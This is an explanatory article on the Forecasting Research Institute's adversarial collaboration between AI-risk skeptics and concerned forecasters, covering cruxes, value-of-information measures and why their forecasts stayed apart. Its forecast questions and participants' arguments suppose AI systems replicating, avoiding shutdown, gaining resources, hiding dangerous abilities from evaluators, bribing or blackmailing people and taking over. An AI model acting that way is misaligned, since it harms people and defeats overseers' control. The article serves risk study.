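| 2100 is too soon for AI that dangerous | Skeptics | Only in passing |
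| Survival needs many separate things to go right | Concerned | No |
| Historical rates are a poor guide to a technology this new | Concerned | Yes |
| AI is progressing very fast | Concerned | Yes |
| AIs with very different goals would all find it useful to gain resources and avoid shutdown | Concerned | Yes |
| Nobody knows how to make AI reliably pursue the goals its makers intend | Concerned | Yes |
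| Competition tempts developers to be careless | Concerned | Yes |

Participants understood most of the other side's arguments, and some could imitate their opponents' tone. A skeptic under the alias Blake, writing on behalf of the concerned, complained of the skeptics' "smug dismissiveness" and their failure to answer the argument about resources and shutdown. It would be hard to claim that these skeptics had never encountered the case for AI risk, as Scott Alexander had suggested of many XPT participants.

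Each group left out or underplayed some of the other's arguments, though. The concerned gave only passing attention to the skeptics' doubts about what AIs would want and how soon they would be dangerous, which FRI considers two of the main sources of the disagreement. The skeptics left out the claim that survival needs many things to go right, which is the reverse of their own favorite argument. They also said far more often than the concerned did that a good reason to worry about AI is that extreme dangers call for caution even when they are unlikely. A skeptic can fully accept that argument and still forecast 0.1%, because it is about what to do rather than how likely the danger is.

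Listing an argument is also a fairly easy test. Participants had spent two months hearing these points, and someone can repeat a point accurately without seeing why anyone finds it convincing. FRI's own researchers judged how well the summaries matched, and they knew which side had written each one. A stricter test would mix real and imitated arguments and ask people from each side to pick out the ones their own colleagues wrote.

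FRI asked participants how satisfied they were with the other group, but not whether they felt it had understood them. Seven of the 11 skeptics were satisfied or very satisfied, and one was dissatisfied. Six of the concerned participants were satisfied or very satisfied, and three were dissatisfied or very dissatisfied. Some people on both sides added that the other group had misunderstood them or had its facts wrong.

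Rosenberg and colleagues acknowledge that deeper understanding might take longer. They call their evidence against poor engagement and misunderstanding as explanations for the disagreement "moderate" in their report's summary and "strong" in its conclusion, and the survey better supports "moderate". Karger was more confident when he spoke to Rodriguez and Harris. He thought FRI could reject the idea that people disagreed because they had not engaged, and he saw no evidence that 1,000 hours would have produced agreement where 50 to 100 had not, but nobody has tried 1,000 hours. The study shows that a few dozen hours of reading, writing and polite conversation are not enough to bring people like these to agreement.

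### The 2024 report and the 2025 article

*Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk (FRI)* (Rosenberg et al., 2024) announced the full report on March 11, 2024. In it, FRI described "mild convergence" between the medians but concluded that neither group had substantially updated toward the other. A journal article, "Belief updating in AI-risk debates", followed in *Risk Analysis* in 2025. Its abstract, available on Tetlock's Wharton School page, covers two studies instead of one and states more bluntly that "neither group changed its long-term risk estimates".

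This is a reasonable conclusion about persuasion, but it goes too far as a description of the 2023 forecasts, because six of the 11 concerned participants lowered theirs, one of them by half. The 2024 wording is more accurate for that group. Unlike the shorter version, it also keeps the distinction between people who do not change their minds and people who change them for reasons other than their opponents' arguments.

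The labels for the two sides also changed, from "concerned" and "skeptics" in the earlier report to "subject-matter experts" and "expert forecasters" in the article's abstract. The older names fit the 2023 participants better, because two of the skeptics were domain experts and several of the concerned had good forecasting records. FRI sorted people by their opinion about AI risk, so the study cannot show how AI experts in general respond to forecasters, or how forecasters respond to AI experts. The article recommends further research with other samples of experts and on subjects other than AI.

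They also give more prominence to evidence that is not yet available. Both groups had preregistered cruxes, which are questions due to be answered by 2030, and said the answers would change their views of the long-term risk.

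## What did each side say would change its mind?

Skeptics said they would worry more if AI systems behaved dangerously in practice. Concerned participants said they would worry less if researchers made real progress on getting AI to pursue the goals its makers intend. Neither side expected to move far by 2030. Learning the answer to FRI's best question for bringing them together would close only about 5% of the gap between a typical pair of opponents.

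### From 250 ideas to 37 questions

The participants and FRI's researchers came up with about 250 possible cruxes. Every two weeks the researchers picked about 11 of the most promising, turned them into questions that would resolve by 2030, and asked everyone to spend about ten minutes on each. This produced 33 quick questions. FRI also wrote four detailed questions, with fuller rules for deciding the answer, and asked for about an hour's work on each. Three were more detailed versions of quick questions, on whether evaluators would find certain dangerous capabilities in AI, whether AI would cause two disasters, the second larger than the first, and whether the United States would adopt a list of AI policies. The fourth was on whether world output would grow by more than 15% in a single year by 2070.

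For every question, participants gave the probability of the event and their forecast of existential catastrophe if it happened. FRI then calculated their forecast if it did not happen from the other numbers. Suppose someone gives catastrophe a 20% chance and thinks there is a 35% chance that by 2030 AI will copy itself and avoid shutdown, which would raise their forecast to 28%. That case contributes 0.35 × 28, or 9.8, of the 20 percentage points. The other 10.2 must come from the remaining 65% of cases, so the forecast without the event is 10.2 ÷ 0.65, or 15.7%.

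Some answers were mathematically inconsistent. For example, if an event has a 5% chance of happening and would raise the chance of catastrophe to 5%, the overall chance of catastrophe must be at least 0.25%, so a forecast of 0.1% is too low. FRI asked people to revise such answers and dropped 13 of 647 sets of forecasts because they were still inconsistent or implied complete certainty. Four of the 13 were on one question, about superforecasters changing their minds, which turned out to be the skeptics' best crux.

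Most participants seem to have treated the events as signs of how much danger there was, as well as causes that could raise or lower it. For example, strict AI laws might reduce the danger, but their passage might also mean that something alarming had happened. So a participant could raise their forecast after new regulation without thinking the regulation would do harm.

### How much is an answer worth?

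FRI ranked the questions by value of information, which is how far a person expects the answer to shift their forecast, averaged over the possible answers. It measured each shift with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard way of comparing two probabilities. If p is the present forecast and q the later one, the divergence is

q × log(q/p) + (1 − q) × log((1 − q)/(1 − p)).

This is the expected improvement in a forecaster's score from switching from p to q, if q is right and the score is the logarithm of the probability given to whatever happens. Value of information is the average of the two divergences, one for each answer, weighted by the probability of that answer. In base-10 logarithms, the example above gives:

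| By 2030, AI copies itself and avoids shutdown | Probability | Later forecast | Divergence from 20% | Probability × divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 35% | 28% | 0.0080 | 0.0028 |
| No | 65% | 15.7% | 0.0027 | 0.0017 |

The value of information is the sum of the last column, about 0.0045. FRI compared this with the value of a crystal ball that shows whether the catastrophe will happen. For someone who puts the chance of catastrophe at 20%, the crystal ball is worth 0.217, so this question has about 2.1% of the maximum value. Few of the real questions scored higher for the median concerned participant.

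### The forecasts

Rosenberg and colleagues published the median answers to all 37 questions. The table gives 18 of them. For comparison, the median forecast of catastrophe at the start of the project was 25% for the concerned group (C) and 0.10% for the skeptics (S).

| Event by 2030 | Chance of event, C | Chance of event, S | Catastrophe if it happens, C | Catastrophe if it happens, S | % of maximum value, C | % of maximum value, S |
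|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three of five named alignment researchers halve their own risk estimates | 20% | 3% | 6% | 0.10% | 2.43 | 0 |
| Two major powers fight a declared war for at least a year | 11.5% | 2% | 40% | 0.20% | 2.04 | 0.00 |
| Experts accept a theoretical solution to alignment | 5% | 5% | 2% | 0.10% | 1.51 | 0.01 |
| Evaluators find that AI can replicate, gain resources and avoid shutdown | 25% | 1% | 25% | 1% | 1.35 | 0.90 |
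| Corporate investment in AI falls to a quarter of its 2021 level | 12% | 5% | 10% | 0.05% | 0.67 | 0.01 |
| AI reliably writes 10,000 lines of code without bugs | 65% | 70% | 25% | 0.12% | 0.48 | 0 |
| The US adopts at least five of 12 listed AI policies | 36% | 50% | 18% | 0.10% | 0.44 | 0.02 |
| The median superforecaster puts AI risk at 5% or more | 30% | 5% | 28% | 1% | 0.43 | 1.15 |
| AI causes 10,000 deaths or $10 billion of damage within three days | 17% | 3% | 32% | 0.25% | 0.41 | 0.01 |
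| AI writes and deploys better AI without being asked | 10% | 2% | 30% | 0.21% | 0.40 | 0.03 |
| Developers try to disable a costly AI after it seeks power | 30% | 5% | 30% | 0.20% | 0.38 | 0.04 |
| AI solves one of a set of famous open mathematics problems | 10% | 20% | 20% | 0.12% | 0.29 | 0 |
| International agreements pause AI development for six months | 5% | 3% | 9% | 0.09% | 0.27 | 0.00 |
| AI causes two disasters, the later one larger | 5% | 0.25% | 17% | 1.3% | 0.22 | 0.01 |
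| AI intentionally sways an election on its own | 2% | 0.3% | 20% | 1% | 0.09 | 0.03 |
| Top superforecasters expect a technology that could wipe out humanity | 40% | 20% | 25% | 0.75% | 0 | 0.45 |
| The US requires testing of AI before deployment | 80% | 10% | 21% | 0.10% | 0 | 0 |
| US growth averages at least 4% a year from 2023 | 25% | 10% | 25% | 0.10% | 0 | 0 |

Each figure is a separate median and may come from a different person, so the numbers in the same row cannot be combined as if one person had given them all.

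The two sides often disagreed about how likely an event was, and they would still disagree widely about the risk of catastrophe if it happened. The median concerned participant gave a 25% chance that evaluators would find the dangerous capabilities, and the median skeptic gave 1%. If the evaluators did find them, the median forecast of catastrophe would be 25% among the concerned and 1% among the skeptics. The gap would be smallest after good news about alignment, when the concerned group's forecast would fall most of the way to the skeptics'. An accepted theoretical solution would leave the medians at 2% and 0.10%. But the concerned group would choose the experts who decide whether such a solution exists, so answers to this question also depend on whom people trust.

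For each side, the most valuable question resolving by 2030 was whether its own peers would change their minds. For skeptics, it was whether the median superforecaster would come to put the risk at 5% or more. For concerned participants, it was whether three of the five alignment researchers, a group that included Paul Christiano and Rohin Shah, would halve their estimates. Seven of the nine skeptics who answered the question about the researchers would not change their forecasts at all. One of them, under the alias Gus, wrote that the researchers "seem to think very differently to me".

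FRI thinks participants treated a change of mind by people they trust as mainly a sign of new evidence. This is reasonable, but it makes these questions less useful as cruxes. They show that skeptics would follow other superforecasters, but not what would persuade those superforecasters. The skeptics' next-best question has the same problem, because it is about what superforecasters will think of future weapons, not whether anyone has built them.

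With 11 people on each side, chance could have produced much of the ranking. To check, FRI drew many random groups of 11 from the participants, allowing repeats, and ranked the questions again each time. The concerned group's top few questions usually stayed near the top. Among the skeptics, the question about superforecasters ranked above each other question in about three quarters of the samples, but much of the order below it was due to chance.

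### Economic growth

Economic growth of 4% a year would not have moved either group's median forecast, although many people expect the economy to be an early sign of transformative AI. More than half of each group saw little connection between such growth and catastrophe. Some pointed out that the US economy grew this fast in the late 1990s, so it could easily do so again without transformative AI. Others thought that economic gains from AI could mean either that people had learned to control it or that it was becoming more powerful.

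Growth above 15% in a single year would be much harder to explain without AI. The median concerned participant gave this a 43% chance by 2070, and the median skeptic gave it 2%. Every skeptic gave it a lower probability than anyone in the concerned group did. For the concerned group, this question had 8.93% of the maximum value, more than any question resolving by 2030.

But the participants disagreed about what such growth would mean for the risk. Ten of the 22 would raise their forecasts of catastrophe, eight would lower them and four would not change them. Within the concerned group, six would lower their forecasts and five would raise them. Vincent, a concerned participant, would forecast 60% if the growth happened and 13.9% if it did not, reasoning that AI able to transform the economy has much in common with AI able to destroy humanity. Stella, also concerned, would forecast 1% with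 the growth and 19.8% without it. The question excluded output from AI outside human control, so Stella took a positive answer to mean that people had learned to control very powerful systems. Vincent and Stella could therefore come to agree that explosive growth is coming and end up further apart on the risk.

### Why skeptics expect to move so little

A person's present forecast should equal the average of the forecasts they might hold later, weighted by how likely each one is. If they expect it to rise or fall on average, they should adjust it now.

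This limits how much a skeptic can expect to change. Suppose Owen, the skeptic in the earlier example, is at 0.1% and thinks there is a chance r that he will later be at 1% or above. Those cases contribute at least r × 1% to his present forecast. The other cases cannot contribute less than zero, so r × 1% can be at most 0.1%, and r can be at most 10%. It can reach 10% only if his forecast falls to zero in every other case. If he gives himself a 5% chance of reaching exactly 1%, his forecast in the other cases must average about 0.05%.

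The same limit applies to single events. McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues note in *Conditional Trees* (2024) that a forecast after an event cannot exceed the present forecast divided by the probability of the event. An event with a 20% chance can raise Owen's forecast from 0.1% to at most 0.5%, while one with a 1% chance can raise it to at most 10%. For someone who starts at 25%, an event with a 20% chance could raise the forecast all the way to 100%.

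During a call for the project, one skeptic guessed that there was a 50% chance that events over the next seven years would change their forecast, and said that any change would almost certainly be upward. They then realized from this that their forecast was probably too low, and raised it tenfold, from 0.000001% to 0.00001%. They later raised it tenfold again, "with frankly very little in the way of logic".

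A small expected update is therefore weak evidence of a closed mind. Even the crystal ball has a value of only 0.0034 for someone whose forecast is 0.1%, compared with 0.244 for someone at 25%, because the skeptic is already almost sure what it will show. Skeptics also expected the alarming questions to change their forecasts little because they thought the events were unlikely. When FRI recalculated the skeptics' values using the concerned group's probabilities for the events, but kept the skeptics' own statements about how they would respond, the median value of the question about dangerous capabilities rose about 120-fold.

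Some results do suggest that skeptics' forecasts were harder to change. The median skeptic would learn essentially nothing from 18 of the 37 questions, compared with seven for the median concerned participant. The limit on expected updates does not require any of these values to be zero. A skeptic may have good reason to think that an AI's coding skill is not evidence about extinction risk, or may not bother to distinguish 0.10% from 0.11% in a ten-minute exercise.

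Different skeptics also cared about different things, which the medians don't show. When FRI took each person's highest-scoring question, the median share of the maximum value was 9.53% for skeptics and 5.29% for the concerned. For a concerned participant at 25%, a share of about 5% could come from an event with a 20% chance of happening that would lower the forecast to about 6% if it happened and raise it to about 30% if it didn't. Choosing each person's highest score from dozens of rough answers exaggerates these shares, but most people on both sides could name something that would matter to them.

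### Rare events with large effects

In conversation, people often use "crux" for anything that would change their mind dramatically, however unlikely it is. FRI called such events "red flags" if they would raise the forecast and "green flags" if they would lower it. It used "crux" only for questions that still matter after accounting for how likely the events are.

The skeptics' clearest warning sign was a pair of escalating AI disasters: one that killed at least 10,000 people or did $1 billion of damage, followed within three years by one that killed 100,000 or did $10 billion of damage. The median skeptic would then raise their forecast from 0.1% to 1.3%, but gave the disasters only a 0.25% chance of happening. If they did not happen, someone with exactly those numbers would lower their forecast only to 0.097%, because they had already thought the disasters very unlikely.

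A long declared war between major powers was a red flag for the concerned group, and it also scored well as a crux because participants thought it fairly likely. One of the group's green flags was a language model that could never describe violence, whatever the input, but remained good at other tasks. The group's median forecast would fall to 8% if developers built such a model and backed it with sound theory. Several participants explained that this guarantee would require a deep understanding of how the models work, and that they did not care much about the descriptions of violence themselves.

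Forecasts about unlikely events were especially unstable. In the quick version of the disasters question, the median concerned participant's forecast would rise to 37% if the disasters happened. In the detailed version, the median would fall to 17%, with individual answers ranging from 6% to 90%. The direction of the change reversed after an hour's thought, so the ten-minute answers to other questions deserve caution too.

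### Which answers would bring the sides together?

The answer to a question can change both sides' forecasts without narrowing the gap between them, since both may move in the same direction by the same amount. FRI therefore calculated a second measure, value of discrimination, for each of the 121 possible pairs of one skeptic and one concerned participant. It is the pair's current disagreement minus their expected disagreement once the answer is known.

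FRI measured disagreement by adding together the divergence of each person's forecast from the other's. This sum is proportional to the gap in probability multiplied by the gap in log odds, so it reflects both. The two people usually disagree about how likely the event is, so FRI combined their probabilities by taking the geometric mean of their odds (the square root of the product). The pair should converge if the result is positive and move apart if it is negative.

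The best question for convergence was whether METR, a nonprofit then known as ARC Evals that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would conclude that leading models could do three things: plan their own replication, acquire resources, and avoid deactivation outside a controlled setting. Counting both its quick and its detailed versions, this question was the best one for 49 of the 121 pairs. The runner-up was best for seven. For the pair with the median percentage reduction on the detailed version, the forecasts of catastrophe were:

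| | Blake, skeptic | Yael, concerned | Gap, percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 0.20% | 22.9% | 22.7 |
| If evaluators find the capabilities | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 |
| If they do not | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 |

Blake gave the finding a 15% chance and Yael gave it 31.5%, for a combined estimate of about 22%. Rosenberg and colleagues report that the gap would shrink from 22.7 to 21.48 points on average, a reduction of 5.35%. They calculated that percentage using the logarithmic measure of disagreement, then applied the percentage to the gap in points. Averaging the gaps in points instead gives about 21.7, so the expected narrowing is only about one point on either calculation.

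Almost all of this narrowing comes from Yael, who would be reassured if years passed without the evaluators finding anything. But Yael does not expect to be reassured on average. If the chance of a positive finding is 31.5%, as Yael believes, the larger gap after a positive finding exactly offsets the smaller gap after a negative one, and the expected gap stays at 22.7 points. If the chance is 15%, as Blake believes, the expected gap falls to about 20.9 points. So the pair can expect to converge only to the extent that Blake is right about how unlikely a positive finding is.

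Other participants would respond very differently to a positive finding. Two skeptics, Gus and Kim, would raise their forecasts to 5%, from 0.5% and 0.02% respectively. Five concerned participants would raise theirs by 5 to 20 points. But Ume, who was also concerned, would drop from 60% to 3%, reasoning that a dangerous AI would hide such abilities, so an AI that displayed them would probably be safe. James, a skeptic, thought a barely positive result would mean little and would lead people to improve safeguards. FRI's report gives two figures for how far the median skeptic would move, 1% in its main tables and 0.25% in an appendix.

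The question about the alignment researchers would increase disagreement between the sides the most. Riley, a concerned participant at 30%, would drop to 15% if the researchers halved their estimates and rise to about 34% if they did not. Claire, a skeptic close to zero, would keep the same forecast either way and gave the researchers only a 1% chance of halving their estimates. Based on the pair's combined probability, the researchers very likely won't do so, so Riley will probably become more worried and the pair's disagreement will probably grow by about 10%.

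Even when people disagree a lot, the answer to a single question could resolve most of their disagreement. A report by the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) imagines two people who put the chance of catastrophe at 1% and 40%. Both think catastrophe is 90% likely if AI causes explosive growth by 2030 and very unlikely if it does not, but one gives that growth a 1% chance and the other gives it 44%. They would almost completely agree once they knew whether the growth had happened. This example contradicts FRI's suggestion that people who disagree a lot probably have no such question, because if they did, they would already disagree less. The real participants could have disagreed in the same way as the imagined pair, but the table of forecasts shows that they mostly did not.

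The project could not show how much several answers together would change a forecast, because FRI never asked for forecasts that assumed more than one event. The separate effects can't simply be added up, because the events are related. For instance, if an AI is found to evade shutdown, its developers are also more likely to try to disable it. Ten alarming answers might change a skeptic's forecast far more than any one of them, or only a little more if the first already provided most of the information.

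### Better questions, and a narrower dispute

FRI's *Conditional Trees* project tested whether interviews could produce better cruxes. Researchers interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters for about an hour each. They asked each person to forecast AI-caused extinction by 2100, then to name plausible events that would change that forecast, at successive dates such as 2030, 2050 and 2070. Each event became a branching point in a tree that led to extinction or survival. Interviewees could win $1,000 if an idea of theirs became one of the most valuable questions.

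The interviews yielded 75 questions. Eight superforecasters from the 2023 collaboration made one-minute forecasts on them, and the researchers used these and other ratings to choose a shorter list for slower forecasts. They compared the results with those for the most popular AI questions on the forecasting sites Metaculus and Manifold. Among questions resolving by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative. The most informative question overall was whether AI would cause large numbers of deaths by 2050 and the response would be ineffective. It scored 6.34% of the maximum value, compared with 0.28% for the best question from the forecasting sites.

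The comparison is a little unfair to the sites, because their users choose questions that interest them and are not looking for signs of extinction. The averages also depend heavily on a few people. For every question, at least one person would learn little or nothing from the answer, and one person's strong response helped put a question about AI systems cutting people off from money, voting, travel, the internet or housing at the top of the 2030 list. Still, superforecasters and a separate group of 11 experts both ranked that question first for 2030, whereas in 2023 each side had preferred questions about its own peers.

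Even this shared crux would not necessarily bring the two groups' forecasts closer. According to McCaslin and colleagues, the event would multiply the superforecasters' average risk estimate of 0.25% by 13.4 and the experts' 16.8% by 1.9, which gives roughly 3.4% and 32%. The experts' estimate would then be about ten times the superforecasters' instead of 67 times, but the gap would grow from about 17 to 29 percentage points.

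A 2025 pilot by METR and FRI had more success with a narrower question. METR and FRI asked eight people with experience in AI research or in forecasting AI progress, and ten superforecasters, whether AI development would speed up threefold before 2029. The speedup would count if any two-year period brought as much progress as the six years from 2018 to 2024. The pilot measured progress in "effective compute", which combines growth in computing power with efficiency gains from better algorithms.

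The median expert gave this a 20% chance and the median superforecaster gave it 8%. When they assumed that AI would outperform human researchers on open-ended projects lasting a month, the medians were 20.5% and 18%. The gap fell from 12 points to 2.5, this time because the superforecasters moved. They would have learned much less from AI beating people on a set of day-long research tasks, because many already expected that by 2027.

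The two groups remained far apart on how faster progress would affect the world. The pilot asked about four extreme events, including world energy use doubling or halving within a year and disasters on the scale of COVID. The experts' medians were above 18% for every event, and the superforecasters' were below 0.5%. Both groups gave higher figures when they assumed a threefold or tenfold acceleration, but the gap did not close. The experts generally took a threefold acceleration to mean that AGI had arrived and would transform energy use. The superforecasters disagreed among themselves about whether it implied AGI, and thought that physical limits and human intervention would probably prevent such extreme effects either way.

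## Why did the gap survive so much discussion?

The two best-supported explanations are that the sides expect very different things to happen after AI becomes powerful, which both expect this century, and that they disagree about what kind of evidence could settle the matter. Two months of argument therefore gave neither side much reason to change its forecast. Trust in one's own peers probably adds to the gap, and the strict wording of FRI's question makes the gap look larger on some measures. There is little evidence on whether personality or motive plays a part.

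### Expectations beyond 2100

In 2023, FRI surveyed both groups about what AI would do over the next thousand years. Rosenberg and colleagues defined "powerful AI" as AI that exceeds human cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant domains. The median skeptic gave it a 90% chance of arriving by 2100, and the median concerned participant gave it 88%. FRI also asked when AI would displace humans as the main force that determines the future, meaning that AI would dominate people at least as much as people dominated other species in 2023. The median answer was 2045 among the concerned and 2450 among the skeptics. Three of the 11 skeptics answered "never".

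Skeptics gave several reasons why AI could beat people at most mental work and still take centuries to displace them. With self-driving cars, the last few difficult situations have taken engineers far longer than the rest, and the same could happen in other jobs. Physical skills also tend to be harder for machines than abstract reasoning, and an AI would need physical skills to take control of resources. Two skeptics expected limited gains from training on text, and said they would reconsider if AI could learn from sensory data as people do. Others thought people might decide not to use powerful AI, or find it too expensive. The median skeptic gave a 20.4% chance that powerful AI would exist by 2100 without being in wide use, compared with 4% for the median concerned participant.

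The concerned group replied that AI as capable as a human researcher would speed up AI research, so far more capable systems would soon follow. They also thought an AI wouldn't need robots, because it could bribe or blackmail people into acting for it.

These differences in timing carry over to forecasts of harm. FRI asked how likely AI was to cause at least one of three outcomes: human extinction, the loss of half the population, or a fall in average well-being to below 4 on a 10-point scale.

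| Period | Concerned | Skeptics |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 3% | 12% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 1% | 20% |
| The whole thousand years | 40% | 30% |

Each figure is a separate median, so the columns do not add up exactly. The concerned group expected nearly all of the danger to come this century, while the skeptics spread it over the whole period. James, a skeptic, said his view would be "substantially different if we were talking about the 22nd, 23rd, or 24th century".

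The two groups' agreement about the next thousand years is weaker than it looks. Extinction and a long period of misery both count as severe harm, so two people can give the same probability while expecting very different futures. At least three quarters of the concerned group also gave severe harm a higher probability than the median skeptic did. If nobody has a track record on questions about 2100, forecasts for 3023 deserve even less weight than forecasts for 2100.

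Timing does not fully explain the gap either. In the survey after the XPT, a large gap remained even when both groups assumed that AI could fully replace human labor by 2070. The 2023 survey, in which participants gave separate forecasts for different routes to extinction by 2100, suggests that the two sides differ most over what AI would do of its own accord. For extinction that AI causes intentionally, the medians were 12% among the concerned and 0.02% among the skeptics, a ratio of 600. For extinction that people cause by misusing AI, they were 0.5% and 0.03%, a ratio of about 17.

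Skeptics argued that an AI could have a vast range of goals, few of which would require killing everyone. Gus put the chance that a superintelligent AI would seek human extinction at 15%, and guessed that other skeptics would find this high. Blake pointed out that people kill the cockroaches in their homes but don't try to kill every cockroach on Earth. Some skeptics added that violence and deception have serious drawbacks, and that an AI that learns from human writing will probably pick up human values.

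The concerned participants answered that an AI could kill people without wanting them dead. Almost any goal is easier to pursue with more resources and with nobody able to switch the AI off, so it might remove people as a threat or use up what they need to live. Stella, who was in the concerned group, doubted that training on human data would instill human values. A system can imitate people's behavior in training without sharing the thinking behind it, and behave quite differently in a new situation.

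### The wording of the question

FRI's definition of existential catastrophe required either extinction or a collapse lasting a million years. Looser definitions bring the two sides closer on one scale but not on the other:

| Question | Concerned | Skeptics | Gap, percentage points | Gap, log odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existential catastrophe by 2100 (final forecasts) | 20% | 0.12% | 19.9 | 5.34 |
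| AI kills over 60% of humanity within five years, before 2100 | 32% | 1% | 31 | 3.84 |
| Any of the severe outcomes by 2100 | 35% | 7.6% | 27.4 | 1.88 |
| Any of the severe outcomes by 3023 | 40% | 30% | 10 | 0.44 |

When the question changes from existential catastrophe to the death of 60% of humanity, the gap in log odds shrinks by more than a quarter, and the ratio of the concerned group's median to the skeptics' falls from 167 to 32. The stricter definition therefore exaggerates the ratio between the two sides. But the gap in percentage points grows by more than half, because many concerned participants also expected disasters that would leave survivors. The groups come close on both scales only when the time horizon is longer.

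A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary argued that the definition left out most of what people fear from AI, and thought it covered only about a quarter of the existential catastrophe they expected. In one of the reader's scenarios, AIs seize power, kill hundreds of millions or billions of people, and leave the survivors a tiny share of the world's resources. In another, AIs obtain legal rights, compete peacefully and end up owning almost everything. Neither would count, because the economy keeps growing and the population never falls below a million, even though humanity loses control of its future in both.

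FRI replied that it had wanted a broader definition, closer to Toby Ord's, but could not find a workable test for a permanent dystopia or the loss of humanity's long-term potential. Its advisers on the concerned side thought extinction and unrecoverable collapse covered enough of the risk. If the reader is right, the concerned group would give forecasts well above 20% on a question about losing control. The gap in percentage points would then grow unless the skeptics' forecasts rose by as much.

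The wording of the displacement question is a more serious problem. A world in which people willingly follow the advice of AIs that serve their interests could count as displacement, and it is unclear whether a gradual merger of humans and machines would count too. FRI acknowledged both points. Some of the 405-year gap between the two medians may therefore exist because participants imagined different outcomes.

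### Capabilities or consequences?

Two studies of other groups help show where people's reasoning about AI diverges. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2025) analyzed 493 episodes of the Lex Fridman podcast, an interview show that often features AI researchers, from 2018 to March 2026. They used language models to split each guest's argument about AI into a conclusion and its premises, and to label each premise as a definition, a present fact, a forecast, a causal claim, or a value judgment. For existential risk, the models paired every optimistic argument with every pessimistic one from a different guest. In 82% of the 9,182 pairs, the two conclusions were incompatible.

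The models then looked for "root" disagreements, which would remain even if the pair settled their other differences. Claims about cause and effect made up 40.1% of the roots, forecasts 25.7%, and values 11.1%. Claims about present facts made up 38.6% of the premises but only 19.0% of the roots.

One of the pairs was Yann LeCun, a prominent AI researcher who thinks the catastrophic risks are overstated, and Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who thinks nobody can control superintelligent AI indefinitely. Both treat extinction as unacceptable, but they disagree about whether AI will improve gradually enough for safety measures to keep up, and whether a world full of well-behaved AIs could recover from the failure of a bad one. Koçak and colleagues describe the wider dispute as "emergence versus design". Optimists tend to see AI as a product whose behavior its makers choose, while pessimists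 expect abilities and failures that its makers did not foresee.

This method has obvious weaknesses. Most of the guests never debated each other, and people do not always say on a podcast what convinced them. About three quarters of the conclusions rested on at least one unstated premise that the models filled in. Speakers left value judgments unstated more often than any other kind of premise, so the models could have missed conflicts over values. But the method did find such conflicts in arguments about AI companions, where they made up a third of all disagreements. Two human reviewers also accepted 196 of 200 extracted arguments without reservation, though they checked only the extraction, not the later comparison of opponents.

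The 2023 collaboration also suggests that differing values are not the main cause of the gap. People can agree on how bad an outcome would be and what to do about it, but still disagree about how likely it is. One skeptic, for example, thought that a 1% chance of AI killing 60% of humanity called for the same policy response as a 25% chance.

The second study, *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, measured how much disagreement concerns AI's abilities and how much concerns their effects. Economists gave probabilities for slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by 2030, and forecast economic growth overall and in each scenario. The researchers then divided the spread in the growth forecasts into parts:

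| Source of the spread in economists' growth forecasts | For 2030 | For 2050 |
|---|---|---|
| Disagreement about the effects of a given level of AI | 16.1% | 19.4% |
| Disagreement about how far AI will progress | 0.3% | 0.3% |
| Each economist's own uncertainty | 83.6% | 80.3% |

Disagreement between economists accounts for about a sixth of the spread in forecasts for 2030, and nearly all of that disagreement is about AI's effects. Tom Cunningham argued the opposite in 2025, writing that "the disagreement is about the AI, not about the economics".

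The economists disagreed about how likely rapid AI progress is, with the middle half giving it a probability between 6.7% and 20%. This disagreement hardly affects their growth forecasts, because they expect similar growth in every scenario. Their median forecasts for 2030 are 2.0% a year in the slowest scenario, 2.6% in the moderate one and 3.3% in the rapid one. An economist who moves 13 percentage points of probability from moderate to rapid progress should therefore raise their growth forecast by only about 0.1 points. But when all the economists assumed rapid progress, the middle half of their growth forecasts still ranged from 2.9% to 4.5%.

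The result depends partly on how the researchers defined the scenarios. "Rapid" progress has no upper limit, so one economist may imagine AI that barely qualifies while another imagines something far more capable. The calculation would count this difference as disagreement about effects. Each scenario also combines mental and physical abilities, although the economists' written explanations suggest that most read the scenarios similarly. The researchers also excluded 11% to 21% of the economists' answers on each question because the numbers were inconsistent with each other.

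The 2023 forecasts have the same problem. Skeptics and concerned participants agreed about "powerful AI", but that label covers both a system slightly better than people at most mental work and one vastly better at everything. Rosenberg and colleagues think one of the main disagreements between the two sides is how long it would take to get from the first to the second. So some of the apparent disagreement about consequences may be about what AI will be able to do after it passes the threshold for "powerful AI". FRI regretted not asking directly about superintelligence.

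### What counts as good evidence

The skeptics' strongest case starts from history. Humanity has survived for hundreds of thousands of years, people usually adopt new technology more slowly than its enthusiasts expect, and predictions of sudden collapse have a poor record. Several skeptics distrusted any forecast that depends on many theoretical steps. Blake said that "whenever theory hits reality, reality usually overwhelms theory". In most fields, researchers can check a theory by observation or with precise mathematics, but in 2023 Blake thought that neither was available for the main arguments about AI risk. Skeptics also expected people to react as the danger grew.

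The concerned thought this was the wrong history. As humans spread, they drove many large animals to extinction on most continents, and the animals could do nothing about it. On this view, people should be surprised if they keep control of the planet alongside something much more intelligent. The concerned also pointed out that a forecaster has to choose which past events count as similar, and that the Industrial Revolution, the panic over the Y2K computer bug and the disappearance of the mammoths suggest very different probabilities. Wesley argued that when comparisons conflict this much, nobody should start out extremely confident.

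Skeptics replied that the comparison with animals is circular, because people design AI and choose what it learns from, whereas mammoths had no control over how humans evolved. The concerned answered that developers do not know how to give AI the goals they intend, so designing it offers less protection than the skeptics suppose.

Both sides agree that extraordinary claims need extraordinary evidence. But skeptics think the extraordinary claim is that AI will kill everyone, while the concerned think it is that people will live safely alongside something smarter than themselves.

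Teshi, a concerned participant, noticed that the two groups calculated the risk in opposite ways. Skeptics multiplied the probabilities of the things that must go wrong for humanity to die out, while the concerned multiplied the probabilities of the things that must go right for it to survive. Suppose that catastrophe requires five failures, each with a 25% chance once the earlier ones have happened. The chance of catastrophe is then 0.25⁵, or about 0.1%. If survival instead requires five successes, each with a 95% chance, the chance of survival is 0.95⁵, or about 77%, which leaves a 23% chance of catastrophe. These two estimates of catastrophe are close to the groups' starting medians of 0.1% and 25%.

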